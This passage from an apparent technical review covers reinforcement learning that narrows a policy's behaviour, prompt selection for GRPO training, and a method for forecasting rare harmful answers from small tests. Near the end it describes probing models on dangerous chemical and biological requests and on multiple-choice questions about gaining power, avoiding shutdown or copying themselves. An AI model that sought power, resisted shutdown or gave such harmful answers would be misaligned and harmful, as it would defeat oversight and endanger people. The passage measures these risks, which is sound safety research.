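where R(i) is the return of attempt i, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and d measures how varied the attempts are. In the grid worlds, d is the share of attempts that visit different sets of rooms, or 0 if they all visit the same ones. Four perfect attempts through the same rooms score 0. Three perfect attempts and one failure, all through different sets of rooms, score 0.75. Every attempt in a set receives the same credit, so training can also reinforce an unsuccessful attempt that explored somewhere new.

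For the test, the researchers moved the agent to random positions in rooms that the original policy sometimes visited. Every task remained solvable. The table shows success from the usual start, then from the altered starts.

| Task | Before reinforcement learning | PPO | REINFORCE | Polychromic PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 34.2% → 30.2% | 46.2% → 21.1% | 73.0% → 41.3% | 80.2% → 60.6% |
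| Hardest mixed instructions | 20.6% → 23.8% | 38.8% → 26.6% | 33.4% → 22.5% | 45.2% → 34.3% |
| Four rooms | 70.4% → 65.0% | 89.2% → 15.3% | 89.6% → 82.7% | 92.4% → 88.7% |

The four-room task closely resembles the loading dock problem. PPO raised success from the usual start by 19 percentage points and lowered it from unusual starts by 50. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, did nearly as well as polychromic PPO on both measures, so reinforcement learning doesn't always cause this drop.

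The new objective may not explain all of the improvement over PPO, because Polychromic PPO also returns the agent to states partway through an episode and makes several new attempts from each, which gives it extra practice there. Returning to such a state is easy with a language model, since it only requires copying the text so far, but Hamid and colleagues did not test their method on large language models.

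Poor prompt coverage can't explain the narrowing in these experiments. Even on the layouts and instructions used in training, policies trained with PPO and REINFORCE had lower pass@k than the original policy when allowed many attempts.

### Choosing prompts during training

Developers can also change which prompts the model practises. *ThinkPrior* (2026) uses the term *silent groups* for groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong, since neither kind gives GRPO anything to compare. With G answers, the chance of a useful mixture is

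1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

For 16 answers, this is almost 100% at p = 0.5, about 81% at p = 0.1 and only 1.6% at p = 0.001.

Several methods try to avoid silent groups. DAPO discards them after generating the answers and then refills the batch, which wastes computation. GRESO skips prompts according to their past rewards, and MoPPS estimates each prompt's success rate from earlier results. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) warns that such records become out of date as the model changes. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) favours prompts with a predicted success rate near one half. Like Goal GAN's selection of medium-difficulty goals, this makes training more efficient but can exclude the situations that the agent almost never handles correctly.

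Other methods give hard prompts more weight or computation. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) increases the weight of prompts with low success rates, which improved learning when reinforcement learning began from scratch. *DARE* (2026) uses more computation to explore hard prompts. If each answer has a success probability of p = 0.001, increasing the group from 16 answers to 256 would raise the chance of at least one success from 1.6% to 23%. According to Tang and colleagues, the natural mix of problems also gives hard ones too little weight. In their maths data, 67.6% of problems needed no more than about 4,000 tokens to solve, and training on too many easy problems stalled progress.

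Rare failures cause the same difficulty as rare successes. If a model answers a prompt correctly 99.9% of the time, all 16 answers are right in 98% of groups, and a method that filters out such groups will usually drop the prompt. *Beyond Variance* (2026) deliberately keeps such prompts, pairing an easy one that produces rare failures with a hard one that produces rare successes so that the model can learn from both. The method is for training reasoning skill with very few prompts, but a harmful answer that appears once in 1,000 attempts would be just as easy to miss.

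Selecting prompts from a pool can't supply ones that the pool lacks. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) adds requirements to existing prompts as the model improves. It does this for tasks where no program can check the answer and a model grades it against a list of criteria. This makes familiar requests harder but doesn't necessarily cover unfamiliar kinds of request.

### Forecasting rare unsafe answers

Results on maths problems don't carry over directly to safety. Training that removes rare answers makes a model less capable if those answers were correct solutions, but safer if they were harmful. Repeated attempts also help on a maths problem, where one correct solution is enough, but they increase the risk for a company that deploys a model at large scale, because one harmful answer among many can be enough to cause damage.

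Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate that risk from a small test. They start with the *elicitation probability* of each query, which is the chance that the model responds to it with a particular unwanted behaviour. A query can have a probability of 1 in 10,000 even if the model has never shown the behaviour in an ordinary test. Over n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one unwanted answer is

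1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If every pᵢ is the same, this is the formula for pass@k.

The highest elicitation probability tends to rise predictably with the number of queries. The method transforms the data so that the trend is roughly straight, fits a line to the ten highest values in the test, and extends it. Suppose the highest probability is typically 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in queries, the forecast is about 0.002 for 10,000 queries and 0.017 for 100,000.

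The researchers tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, and the method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which is quicker to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, forecasts of whether the highest probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

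Jones and colleagues also examined misaligned choices by giving a model 100,000 different sets of background instructions and asking it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a simpler statistical method. A model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does when it acts freely.

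These forecasts need accurate estimates of very small probabilities, which take a very large number of samples to obtain by repeated sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a more efficient estimator that searches for the rare event in the model's internal activity, because text is hard to vary gradually. Its estimates could be used in the forecasts.

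The forecasts can reveal more than the 3/n bound, which uses only whether each test produced a failure, but they are reliable only if the trend among the test queries continues. Suppose 1 query in 100,000 is of an unusual kind that produces a harmful answer half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none of these, so the ten highest probabilities would all come from ordinary queries and might not reflect the danger. A million queries in deployment would include about ten of the unusual kind, which would produce about five harmful answers.

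Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when deployment queries come from a different distribution. They also didn't vary the prompts used in reinforcement learning, so their experiments don't show whether a narrow set of training prompts makes unsafe answers to unusual prompts more likely.
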